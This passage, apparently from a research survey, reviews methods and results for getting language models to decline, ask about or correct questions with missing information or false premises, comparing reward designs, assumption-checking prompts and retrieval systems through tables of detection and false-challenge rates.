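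The model can earn the consistency reward whichever verdict it gives, so that reward doesn't affect when declining earns more reward than answering. The table compares the four task rewards at p = 0.8. "Wrong answer" includes any answer to an unanswerable problem.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declining a sound problem | Declining an unanswerable one | Decline when u is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
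| Ternary | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| SUM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Abstain-R1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.64 to 0.86 |

Gu and colleagues compared Judge-Then-Solve with prompting the model to check for missing information and with training on the task reward alone. They tested on Fan and colleagues' problems and parts of AbstentionBench, including medical questions.

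| Model and method | Faulty: noticed | Faulty: declined | Sound: answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek 14B, task reward alone | 64.7% | 52.7% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% |
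| Qwen3 30B, task reward alone | 69.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% |

With Judge-Then-Solve, both models declined to answer almost every time they noticed a fault, partly because the format makes them stop after an "unanswerable" verdict. Replies to faulty problems also became much shorter, from about 2,600 tokens to 350 for DeepSeek. But for Qwen3, the method was no better than the prompt at noticing faults.

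Whether the method is worth using depends on how common faulty problems are. Compared with the prompt, it made Qwen3 decline 6.6 percentage points more of the faulty problems and 4.1 points more of the sound ones. If answering a faulty problem is as bad as declining a sound one, the method is better than the prompt only when more than 38% of all problems are faulty. For DeepSeek the increases were 35.8 and 7.2 points, so the break-even point is about 17%. In medicine an unsupported answer may be much worse than a needless refusal, which would lower both break-even points.

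Training with the task reward alone barely reduced performance on sound problems. Gu and colleagues also tested both models trained this way on 450 hard competition problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. Both solved about as many as before or slightly more, and less of their reasoning was unproductive second-guessing.

### Asking and answering conditionally

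Sometimes a model can do better than decline. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, reward five kinds of reply to a missing-premise problem. Applied to the child's drawing in which the sun has two more eyes than the moon, their scale looks like this:

| Reply | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| How many eyes does the moon have? | Asks | 1.0 |
| If the moon has m eyes, the sun has m + 2. | Answers conditionally | 0.6 |
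| There isn't enough information to say. | Abstains | 0.3 |
| Assuming the moon has two, the sun has four. | States an assumption | −0.3 |
| Four. | Invents the missing fact silently | −1.0 |

Putting the question above the conditional answer is a judgement call, since m + 2 may be all the person needs.

To make training data, Tong and colleagues had a model graph how each step in the solution to a sound problem depends on the given facts. Their program then removed a fact needed for the answer, or made it vague, and had the problem rewritten so that it still read naturally. A model filtered out failures, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on 93% of 556 problems. This process produced 120,000 training problems and a test set of 274, which came from a separate pool that people checked. In the main experiments, about 30% of the training problems had a missing premise.

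The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, which had a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The "I don't know" reward comes from SUM. GPT-5 sorted the replies into the five kinds, and the missing-premise score averages the points for each kind.

| Training | Missing-premise score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 22.8 | 83.7% | 37.1% |
| Answer-only reward | 8.7 | 93.9% | 64.6% |
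| "I don't know" reward | 48.7 | 88.0% | 63.3% |
| Five-level reward | 51.7 | 91.5% | 64.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding refusals at all. The finer five-level reward added 3.0 points here, 7.8 for Qwen3 14B and 2.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, and on 274 problems the smaller gaps could be chance. The test also uses the same five categories as the reward, which favours the method trained on them. Better evidence for the five-level reward is that Qwen3 8B lost less accuracy on school mathematics with it. During training the model quickly learned to abstain, and only later began to replace some of those refusals with questions and conditional answers.

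On UMWP, answer-only training lowered the five-level score from 33.5 to 8.8, while the plain refusal rate rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.1%. That small change is hard to reconcile with the other results. Shi and colleagues found that answer-only training nearly eliminated refusals on the same kind of problem. Their use of older models and an exact-phrase requirement may explain some of the difference, but the size of the "hallucination tax" evidently depends on how one measures it.

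Under the five-level reward, the model gets credit for asking a question but never receives the reply. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models in conversations of up to four turns. They deleted a sentence containing a number from some mathematics problems and mixed these with an equal number of complete ones. When the model reports that information is missing, the training program supplies the deleted sentence so that the model can solve the problem. The model earns 0.3 for spotting the gap, halved for every turn already wasted, and 0.7 for solving the problem. It is penalised 2 for requesting information when the problem is complete.

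With reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 1.5B went from detecting 4.6% of the gaps to 90.8%, and from solving 1.8% of the problems to 61.6%. Fine-tuning on the same data reached 64.6% and 31.6%. With the 3-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning detected slightly more gaps (90.3% against 88.0%), but reinforcement learning still solved more problems (73.5% against 62.7%), so it helped the larger model mainly with using the missing fact once it was supplied. The phrase "insufficient information" marks a request, so the model can apparently get the missing sentence without specifying which fact it needs, which a real person would have to be told.

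### Refusing to act on a bad analysis

All of these rewards rely on problems that someone knows for certain to be answerable or unanswerable. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, October 2026) uses a less clear-cut kind of problem. The model is given a claim based on a statistical mistake, such as looking only at survivors, and asked to act on the analysis. It should object even though nobody has asked whether the claim holds. This is closer to a false premise than a problem with a number deleted, because the request takes the analysis for granted.

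Yin compared four versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. The trained version was fine-tuned on 1,063 examples and then underwent reinforcement learning with a penalty for rejecting sound claims. The placebo version had the same training, but with the example replies shuffled among the prompts.

| Version | Faulty claims correctly refused | Sound claims wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25% | 8.9% |
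| DeepSeek-R1 14B (general reasoning training) | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained on this task | 100% | 1.1% |
| Placebo | 5% | 91.1% |

When Yin directly asked the ordinary Qwen model to evaluate the claims, it caught 75% to 85% of the faulty ones. Its main difficulty was therefore raising an objection without being asked, as with the metallurgy question about quenching and tempering. The placebo result shows that careless labels can teach a model to reject almost everything.

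The perfect score is much weaker evidence than it looks because the 40 graded replies for each version came from only eight task templates, and the training examples came from the same families of tasks. If each template counts as one task, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. All but five of the 281 sound claims also resembled the training data. Other models did the grading, and Yin didn't record which ones.

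The experiment also can't show whether the reward helped, since the model already refused every faulty claim after fine-tuning alone. The automatic judge that supplied the reward was unreliable. It marked 56.2% of the placebo's replies to faulty claims as correct, while the later graders accepted 5%. The trained model still didn't check the numbers in an analysis. It apparently learned to recognise kinds of mistake and object to them, which may not help with new kinds.

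### False premises are mostly untested

SUM, Judge-Then-Solve and the two clarification methods train on problems with a fault that a careful reader can find in the text. A few of these problems have impossible conditions, but most are missing information. Abstain-R1's fine-tuning examples include some false premises, but the published results don't report performance on them separately. Its reinforcement learning uses SUM. The ternary reward covers any question the model might get wrong and doesn't single out those with a false premise.

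Pan and colleagues report results on (QA)², a set of search queries split evenly between false and true premises. After training with the ternary reward on 656 factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B declined or challenged 46.7% of the false-premise questions, and Qwen3 8B did so for 87.7%. TIAR's adjustment left Llama's figure unchanged and raised Qwen3's to 89.5%. If the test kept that even split, the precision figures imply that Llama also declined or challenged about 14% of the questions with true premises, and Qwen3 about 35%.

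Methods without a reward did about as well. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies gave 45.6% for Llama and 90.2% for Qwen3. DPO on pairs that prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, with no corrections among them, gave 47.0% and 88.8%. On this test, the base model mattered far more than the training method.

None of these rewards is specifically for correcting a false premise, but the one in Abstain-R1 would need little change. A model could receive 0.3 for objecting to a false-premise question, another 0.7 if its correction matches a reference, and −1 for objecting to the paired question with a true premise. FalseQA already has the paired questions and the reference explanations. Making more data would be harder than it was for SUM, because someone has to check each false premise against real-world facts.

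## Can a model list a question's assumptions and check them itself?

A model can list a question's assumptions very well but is much less reliable at checking them. When researchers gave five models correctly written assumptions to judge, all five rejected at least 92% of the false ones, but four also rejected at least 74% of the true ones. Still, the approach needs no training, so nobody has to write corrections or verify thousands of false premises in advance, and the list shows exactly which assumption the model rejected.

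### One question from start to finish

*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (August 2026) presents a method called DEDUCE and shows how it handles several questions. One states that the chemist William Lipscomb won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1976, then asks why he won the chemistry prize in 1977. He won only one Nobel Prize, for chemistry, in 1976. Without DEDUCE, a model described the work that earned him the prize but did not correct either error.

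In this method, the model first lists everything the question assumes, in short sentences that make sense on their own. It then judges each sentence in a separate prompt.

| Extracted claim | Model's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lipscomb won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1976 | False | False |
| Lipscomb won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1977 | False | False |
| There is a specific reason why Lipscomb won the chemistry prize in 1977 | True | False |

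The last verdict is wrong, because there can be no reason for a prize he didn't win. The mistake did no harm here, since the model had already rejected the claim about 1977. The model then summarised the errors and planned a reply. The final answer denied that he won the physics prize, gave the right prize and year, and explained that he won it for his work on boranes, compounds of boron and hydrogen.

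The reason to judge each claim separately is that models seem to do better with a claim on its own than with a question that assumes it. Hu and colleagues saw this in their pilot test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Large Language Models Against Inductive Instructions with Dual-critique Prompting*, found the same on a larger scale. They took 150 false claims from a collection of Chinese rumours and turned each into one request to check the claim, three questions that assumed it, and three requests for a piece of writing based on it. ChatGPT replied without errors to about 90% of the checking requests but only about 20% of the writing requests. However, neither experiment included direct checks of true claims as a control.

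### Writing the assumptions down

In 2021, Kim and colleagues used rules to extract presuppositions from questions. They parsed each question, and a rule for each trigger copied part of it into a template. For example, "When was it discovered that the sun rotates" yields "the sun rotates", and "What do the colors on Ecuador's flag mean" yields "Ecuador has flag".

One of the researchers read 162 presuppositions that the program produced from 53 questions and judged 134 of them (82.7%) valid. Another 18 were ungrammatical, and 10 were grammatical but not assumed by the question. For example, the rule that turns "Elsa's sister" into "Elsa has sister" also turns "Bachelor's degree" into "Bachelor has degree". The program also outputs that Estella has a mother when a question asks who Pip *believes* is Estella's mother, although the question assumes only that Pip believes she has one. With about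 three presuppositions per question, an 82.7% success rate would mean that only 56% of questions get a fully valid list, if the errors were independent.

*PreWoMe* uses GPT-4 instead of rules to list a question's presuppositions. The prompt includes six example questions with their presuppositions. In a sample of 150 questions, 391 of the 395 presuppositions GPT-4 listed (99%) were valid. The questions differ from those in the 2021 test, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

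Both counts measure whether the listed assumptions belong on the list, not whether the list is complete. Omissions matter because the model never checks an assumption it hasn't listed. Trigger-based rules will miss many of the false premises in CREPE. A language model can look beyond triggers, and the extraction prompt in DEDUCE includes an instruction to consider what the person is trying to find out.

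*PreWoMe* also adds to every list the assumption that the question has one clear answer. This assumption is false for "Who won the war between Ethiopia and Italy?", because there were two wars with different winners. The method can therefore treat ambiguity as another false assumption, and the model then names the winner of each war.

### From a list to an answer

To test the checking step, Kim and colleagues corrected the generated presuppositions by hand and labelled 462 of them by whether a given Wikipedia article supported them. They then tried several programs that test whether one text follows from another. In the basic version, a program compared the presupposition with each sentence of the article and accepted it if any one sentence supported it. The longer the article, the more likely this rule is to accept an unsupported presupposition. If a program wrongly finds support in 1% of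 sentences, independently, it will accept 63% of unsupported presuppositions in a 100-sentence article.

The best system was a weak checker. It labelled 79% of the 228 presuppositions in the test set correctly, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 78%, or about two fewer correct answers. The system was better at recognising the rarer label, so its average F1 over the two labels was 0.60, compared with 0.44 for always choosing the more common one.

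Kim and colleagues also fed the presuppositions and verdicts to a question-answering model. Its accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose from 69.5% to 70.3%. With the presuppositions alone it reached 70.2%, so the verdicts added almost nothing. In one case, the original model had named an actress when asked who played David Brent's girlfriend in *The Office*, and the new one correctly marked the question as having no answer in the article. Because a single article can't settle most matters, the system's explanations use the phrase "could not verify" instead of calling an assumption false.

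In *PreWoMe*, GPT-4 checks the whole list at once. It writes "feedback", which states whether any assumption is false, and an "action", which is an instruction for how to reply. For a question about the only Indian to win an Oscar for music, the feedback is that more than one has won, and the action is to correct this and answer accordingly. A final prompt contains the question, feedback and action.

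On the false-premise half of (QA)², the method raised GPT-4's score from 22.8 to 28.3 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. Leaving out the list of assumptions lowered the score to 22.9, and leaving out the feedback and action lowered it to 23.3, so nearly all of the gain depends on having both. Better feedback also helped GPT-3.5, which scored 24.8 with its own feedback and 26.6 with GPT-4's.

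In its feedback, GPT-4 recognised 74.4% of the false-premise questions. *PreWoMe* uses biomedical questions written by experts as a control. GPT-4 claimed a false premise in 6.6% of these and ambiguity in another 18.5%, so most of the false alarms came from the added assumption that a question has a single clear answer. The controls look quite unlike the faulty search queries, and the false-challenge rate would probably be higher on closely matched questions. When GPT-4 misjudged a false-premise question in its feedback, the final answer scored lower than its unaided answer (21.9 against 24.0). Since 99% of the listed assumptions were valid, GPT-4 probably made most of these errors when judging the assumptions.

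In *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, Wang and Blanco (2025) give the model retrieved evidence and have it validate each assumption separately. In tests on five models, the evidence helped, and validating the assumptions separately helped further.

### Prompts that skip the list

A simpler approach is to ask the model to look for errors without listing any assumptions. Dual-critique prompting, from the study of Chinese rumours, asks the model to criticise the user's request for false information and its own reply for inaccuracy, in either one prompt or two. The researchers report that this consistently improved several models, with and without worked examples. In a later test by a different team, Wang and colleagues, the one-prompt version raised the share of Cancer-Myth questions that Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected from 29% to 54%, but the model also began telling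 people they were mistaken in 11% of cases where their question was sound.

An even simpler prompt just warns the model that the question may contain errors. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* reports what this did to accuracy on a sample of questions:

| Model | False premise, no hint | False premise, with hint | Sound version, no hint | Sound version, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
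| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.6% | 43.0% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3% | 12.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.2% | 22.6% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% | 59.1% |

The hint barely hurt performance on sound questions, but it helped only two of the four models. Those two still failed on most of the false premises, so a warning like this cannot replace a method that makes the model examine each assumption.

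### Planning the correction

DEDUCE adds a planning stage between checking and answering. After judging the claims one by one, the model looks for contradictions among them. Then, as a "generator", it drafts a plan for correcting the errors; as a "reviewer", it looks for missed errors and overcorrection; and as an "arbiter", it settles any disagreement. In a second version, a model learns to imitate successful outputs of this procedure, so that it doesn't need all the separate prompts.

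The table gives accuracy on FalseQA and MisFactQA. MisFactQA was built for the study, and its questions each contain one or more planted errors. Plain fine-tuning and the fine-tuned version of DEDUCE both used other questions from these sets for training.

| Model and test set | No help | Plain fine-tuning | DEDUCE prompts | DEDUCE fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, FalseQA | 51.6% | 65.7% | 70.6% | 77.8% |
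| Llama 3.1 8B, FalseQA | 43.8% | 48.4% | 69.0% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, FalseQA | 37.0% | 53.6% | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MisFactQA | 39.0% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MisFactQA | 30.2% | 44.6% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MisFactQA | 24.2% | 37.5% | 57.8% | 65.0% |

These gains are large, and a model judge agreed almost perfectly with human judges on a sample of 100 replies. But simpler methods sometimes came close. Llama scored 64.0% on MisFactQA with worked examples in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 83.8% on the same test with worked examples and 84.6% with DEDUCE.

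Listing and checking assumptions contributed less to these gains than planning did. When the researchers removed the summary of detected errors, Llama's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 67.9% on FalseQA and from 70.0% to 65.6% on MisFactQA. Removing the plan lowered it to 60.7% on FalseQA and 44.8% on MisFactQA. The planning prompt itself tells the model to analyse the errors in the question, and the final prompt states that the question contains errors. Both prompts therefore assume that the question is faulty, which is nearly always true on a test consisting of faulty questions.

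Most questions in ordinary use are sound, so it matters how often a model wrongly challenges them. The study doesn't report this false-challenge rate, although its FalseQA test set has 213 sound questions alongside 687 faulty ones. Errors in checking assumptions can also go unnoticed. In one published case, the model was asked what kind of clothing is illegal in the United States. It extracted the claim that some clothing is illegal there and marked it false. The claim is true according to the reference answer, which is that most clothing is legal apart from certain masks. The model still got full credit because it picked the right option from a list of four.

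### Testing the checker on its own

The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues tested checking separately from extraction by giving models the questions' actual presuppositions and asking for a one-word verdict of "true" or "false". For Syn-QA², the researchers rebuilt 300 true and 300 false presuppositions from the facts behind the questions. For Cancer-Myth, they used 100 false presuppositions that came with the questions and wrote out 116 true ones from the questions without false premises.

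The models judged each presupposition with no evidence, with the four passages a search program ranked most relevant, and with all the available passages. The passages came mainly from Wikipedia and, for the cancer questions, from web pages linked in the dataset. MiniCheck is a small model built to check claims against documents, so it was tested only with passages. Each cell gives the percentage of false presuppositions the model rejected, followed by the percentage of true ones it accepted.

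| Syn-QA² | No evidence | Four passages | All passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0 / 22.7 | 95.0 / 44.3 | 99.0 / 12.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 96.3 / 15.0 | 81.7 / 42.3 | 97.3 / 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3 / 26.0 | 96.7 / 32.0 | 97.3 / 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98.0 / 9.0 | 95.0 / 43.0 | 67.3 / 45.3 |
| MiniCheck | – | 96.7 / 40.3 | 97.0 / 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3 / 74.0 | 95.0 / 67.7 | 95.0 / 66.0 |
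| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 92.3 / 71.7 | 95.7 / 53.0 | 96.7 / 51.0 |

| Cancer-Myth | No evidence | Four passages | All passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97 / 22.4 | 94 / 42.2 | 100 / 16.4 |
| Med42 8B (Llama 3 trained for medicine) | 95 / 31.0 | 96 / 32.8 | 98 / 20.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 100 / 17.2 | 93 / 8.6 | 100 / 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 / 15.5 | 97 / 12.9 | 100 / 6.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98 / 23.3 | 96 / 16.4 | 61 / 37.1 |
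| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 / 32.8 | 95 / 26.7 | 98 / 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 98 / 21.6 | 96 / 17.2 | 96 / 12.9 |

MiniCheck accepted only about 11% of the true cancer presuppositions. With web search, Gemini accepted 76.3% of the true presuppositions in Syn-QA² and 31.0% of those in Cancer-Myth, about the same as with no evidence.

With reasoning on, Gemini accepted fewer true presuppositions in all eight comparisons, including those with web search. The drop ranged from 0.3 points with web search on Syn-QA² to 15 points when Gemini had all the Syn-QA² passages. Its score on false presuppositions changed by at most five points. The test covered only one model, but the result fits the earlier finding by Sathyanathan and colleagues that reasoning made Qwen 3 8B dispute more false claims and accept fewer true ones.

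Wang and colleagues conclude that a few passages help the smaller open models. The Syn-QA² results support this, since all four models accepted more true presuppositions with four passages than with none, although OLMo also missed more false ones. In the cancer results, Llama improved by 20 points and Med42 by 2, but OLMo, Qwen and Gemma got worse. Gemini also accepted fewer true presuppositions with passages than without.

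Supplying all the passages usually made the smaller models reject even more. Gemma was an exception, but with all the cancer passages it rejected 61% of the false presuppositions and failed to accept 63% of the true ones, so its verdicts barely depended on whether a presupposition was true. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text and short context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) caused some of these problems.

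### Knowledge or a habit of saying "false"?

A high score on false presuppositions can reflect a habit of saying "false" rather than knowledge. A simple model shows how. Suppose a checker recognises whether an assumption is true in a share k of cases. In the rest it can't tell, and says "false" a share b of the time. Its detection rate D on false assumptions and its rate F of wrongly rejecting true ones are then

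D = k + (1 − k)b

F = (1 − k)b

Subtracting gives k = D − F. For Llama 3 8B on Syn-QA² without evidence, D is 96.0% and F is 77.3%, so k is about 19% and b about 95%. If Llama had recognised nothing but still guessed "false" at rate b, it would have rejected 95% of the false presuppositions. Its score of 96% is therefore almost no evidence of what it knows.

Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly lower than Llama on the false presuppositions (92.3%) but was far better at distinguishing true presuppositions from false ones. By the same calculation, its k is about 66%, and it labeled roughly 77% of the remaining cases "false". On Cancer-Myth, its k was only about 26%. These figures are rough because real checkers don't divide cases so neatly into those they can judge and those where they guess.

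Wang and colleagues link the habit to earlier evidence that language models tend to reject a presupposition whether or not it is true. The test format may strengthen the habit. Many Syn-QA² presuppositions concern obscure people, and a model with no information about a family relationship between two of them could not answer "cannot tell". When Sathyanathan and colleagues asked neutral questions and let models reply in full, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on true and false claims. Their test used different claims and a different model, so it only weakly suggests that the habit depends partly on how the question is asked.

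Some of the cancer labels are also doubtful. In one sound question, a man writes that his pregnant wife has breast cancer, that her oncologist strongly recommended ending the pregnancy, and that the couple want to find a surrogate. The researchers wrote the presupposition as a general claim that doctors recommend ending a pregnancy as part of breast cancer treatment. The model sees only this claim, not the couple's circumstances, and could reasonably reject it. The researchers marked such cases as coming from a doctor's advice but still counted them as true. The cancer results therefore probably exaggerate the error rate. The Syn-QA² results are more trustworthy because that dataset's true presuppositions come from a database of facts.

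Whenever a model rewrites an assumption as a standalone claim, it removes the misleading question around it, but it can also remove the details that made the assumption true.

### How errors add up

Most questions contain several assumptions, and a checker that wrongly rejects any one of them will challenge a sound question. If it rejects each true assumption with probability e, independently, the share of sound questions with n assumptions that it challenges is

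1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model checks four assumptions with an independent 10% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The table gives other cases, including the 26% error rate of Gemini 3 Flash on Syn-QA² without evidence.

| True assumptions in the question | e = 1% | e = 5% | e = 10% | e = 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% | 45% |
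| 4 | 4% | 19% | 34% | 70% |

The checker can wrongly reject at most 1.3% of true assumptions if it is to challenge no more than 5% of sound questions with four assumptions. A longer list lowers this limit, so extracting every trivial assumption for completeness makes the checker more likely to challenge sound questions.

The same errors affect questions that do have a false premise. Suppose one of four assumptions is false and the checker rejects each of the three true ones 10% of the time. In 27% of such questions, the person will receive at least one false correction, whether or not the checker finds the real mistake. A detection rate that counts any objection would hide these false corrections.

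Independence between a checker's mistakes is a strong assumption. With four assumptions per question and a 10% error rate on each, the checker would wrongly challenge 10% of sound questions if its mistakes always fell on the same questions, and 40% if no two mistakes ever fell on the same question. Trivial assumptions, such as that the sun exists, are also much easier to accept than the ones in the component test.

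The complete systems don't follow the formula closely. When Wang and colleagues had models extract and check assumptions without evidence on Syn-QA², Gemini wrongly said that 26% of sound questions contained a mistake, the same as its error rate on single presuppositions. Llama's error rate was 91%, up from 77% on single presuppositions, while Gemma's was 56%, down from 91%. A model can extract easier assumptions than the ones researchers gave it, or ignore a verdict when it writes the final answer, and either would lower the rate.

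A checker could also label an assumption "false" only when it has a specific reason to reject it, and "cannot tell" otherwise. When the label is "cannot tell", the model could answer normally or mention that it hadn't confirmed the assumption. None of these experiments measured how many wrong rejections this would prevent.

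## What does looking up evidence before answering add?

Looking up evidence helps a model catch false premises if the search finds relevant text, but searches often fail to find any. GPT-4o judged 72% of the search-engine questions in (QA)² correctly from memory, 76% with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia, and 86% with evidence that people supplied. The model must also decide what to conclude when it finds nothing, because people seldom write down that something never happened.

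### From a question to a verdict

Wang and Blanco give the example "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?" A model rewrites the question as a statement, "The San Andreas Fault has erupted before." A search program uses the question or the statement as a query and returns a few sentences. A checker, usually a language model, decides whether they support or contradict the statement, and its verdict goes into the prompt for the final answer. Here, the evidence is that the fault is a transform fault, that no lithosphere (the Earth's rigid outer layer) is lost at such faults, and that most volcanic activity occurs where it is being lost. The evidence doesn't state whether this fault has erupted, so the checker has to infer that it hasn't.

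A search query can contain the same false premise as the question. For example, searching for the date of a fault's last eruption assumes that it has erupted. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) break claims into questions without such assumptions, which improved claim checking by up to 2–5%. For the fault, such a question would be "Has it ever erupted?"

### Checking a question against a database

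Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, check questions against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples. GPT-4o-mini first converts the question into a logical form, which names a relation and the things it connects. A question about whether *The Return of the King* received a nomination for the best-director Oscar becomes

Nominated(The Return of the King, Best Director Oscar)

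A program then searches the graph for matching facts. One version retrieves the single triple closest in meaning to the logical form. Another, called G-retriever, retrieves a connected group of triples. GPT-4o-mini uses the retrieved facts and the logical form to check whether the question contains a false premise. If it detects one, the program adds "Note: This question contains a false premise." to the original question before passing it to the answering model. Otherwise, the program passes on the question unchanged.

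Qin and colleagues tested the checking step on three datasets. KG-FPQ's yes-or-no questions about films and other art were made from the graph itself. CREAK contains claims that require both facts and common sense to judge, and FEVER contains claims based on Wikipedia sentences. Each cell gives the percentage of false items that the checker flagged, followed by the percentage of true items it wrongly flagged.

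| Test and retrieval method | No retrieval | Retrieval, original wording | Retrieval, logical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-FPQ, closest triple | 44 / 27 | 33 / 20 | 60 / 13 |
| KG-FPQ, G-retriever | 44 / 27 | 89 / 13 | 94 / 1 |
| KG-FPQ with longer wording, closest triple | 2 / 50 | 86 / 7 | 94 / 27 |
| KG-FPQ with longer wording, G-retriever | 2 / 50 | 69 / 27 | 98 / 53 |
| CREAK, closest triple | 73 / 10 | 62 / 13 | 88 / 7 |
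| CREAK, G-retriever | 73 / 10 | 25 / 7 | 93 / 16 |
| FEVER, closest text | 19 / 2 | 96 / 39 | 94 / 16 |

The logical form improved detection on every dataset except FEVER, where it reduced false alarms instead. On the other datasets, its effect on false alarms varied. G-retriever looks nearly perfect on the short KG-FPQ questions, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the sound ones after a model rewrote them to be longer, as people might phrase them. With Llama 3.1 8B as the checker, it wrongly flagged 60% of the sound questions even in their short form.

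These false-alarm rates are very imprecise. Most of the KG-FPQ figures fit a test with 90 false questions and only 15 sound ones, so 53% means eight questions. (The published rate behind the 1% is 0.95%, which fits one error in 105 questions but no whole number of errors in 15.)

Adding the note raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on KG-FPQ from 83.8% to 92.4%. Five other models each answered only one to three more of the 105 questions correctly. A vaguer hint that the question *may* contain a false premise helped GPT-4o-mini just as much, but it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 92.4% to 86.7%. Supplying the retrieved facts without a verdict lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 87.6% to 71.4%. But the right answer is "no" for six questions in seven, so always answering "no" would score 85.7%, more than GPT-4o-mini scored without help.

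A larger problem is that these yes-or-no questions, like "Does the sun have eyes?", don't really have false premises, so the note practically gives the model the answer "no". With a real false-premise question, the model would still have to work out which premise was false. When Wang and Blanco told GPT-4o that a question contained a false assumption and asked for an explanation, it identified the assumption in 93% of sampled FalseQA questions and 86% of those from (QA)², but only 67% of those from CREPE.

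### Is it the same as fact-checking?

Finding false premises seems to take more than checking whether a statement is false. Wang and Blanco had GPT-4 turn each question into a statement, then used MiniCheck, a fact-checking program, to compare the statement with retrieved evidence. On (QA)², this was about as accurate as asking GPT-4o directly whether the question had a false assumption (73.3% against 72.3%). On CREPE it was much worse, with an F1 of 52.6 against 62.6. Evidence supplied by people raised MiniCheck's F1 on CREPE only to 54.4.

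Many CREPE questions become true statements when rephrased. For example, someone who asks how we can see the moon in the middle of the day wrongly assumes that it should be visible only at night. Rephrasing the question gives the statement that we can see the moon in the middle of the day, which the asker already knows and which omits the false assumption.

Wang and Blanco therefore also asked language models to look for false assumptions in the question itself, with up to ten retrieved sentences as evidence. In another version, GPT-4o listed the question's assumptions (4.7 on average) and the model checked each one. The question counted as faulty if any assumption was false. The table gives F1 for CREPE and accuracy for the other two sets.

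| Model and test set | Question alone | With retrieved evidence | With listed assumptions | With both | Question with evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, (QA)² | 72.3 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 73.9 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o, CREPE | 62.6 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o, FalseQA | 73.8 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 86.0 | – |
| Llama 3 70B, (QA)² | 55.4 | 63.3 | 60.5 | 65.8 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, CREPE | 52.5 | 62.3 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 74.8 |
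| Llama 3 70B, FalseQA | 72.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 85.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B, (QA)² | 50.7 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 60.7 | 72.4 |
| Mistral 7B, CREPE | 48.6 | 55.2 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Mistral 7B, FalseQA | 57.2 | 59.0 | 60.1 | 63.2 | – |

Retrieved evidence helped in every row, and Wang and Blanco report that it also helped Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Adding the list of assumptions improved on evidence alone in seven of the nine rows. The two aids overlap, though, since evidence added less than half a point on CREPE once GPT-4o had the list. List quality also matters. Mistral 7B's CREPE score fell to about 32 when it wrote its own list.

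The evidence also needs to come from outside the model. When GPT-4o wrote its own background text, its accuracy on (QA)² fell from 72.3% to 67.0%, probably because it relied on errors in that text.

On FalseQA, the best version of the system was about as accurate as MACAW, the model that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned, but its errors were different. Of its errors, 87.5% were sound questions wrongly flagged as having false premises. Since half of the questions are sound, it must have wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound questions and missed only about 4% of the false premises. MACAW with replay wrongly flagged 12% of the sound questions and missed 14% of the false premises. Wang and Blanco suspect that the sound questions in FalseQA confuse models because many are unnatural, such as "What is the length of the arm?"

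### How much depends on finding the right text

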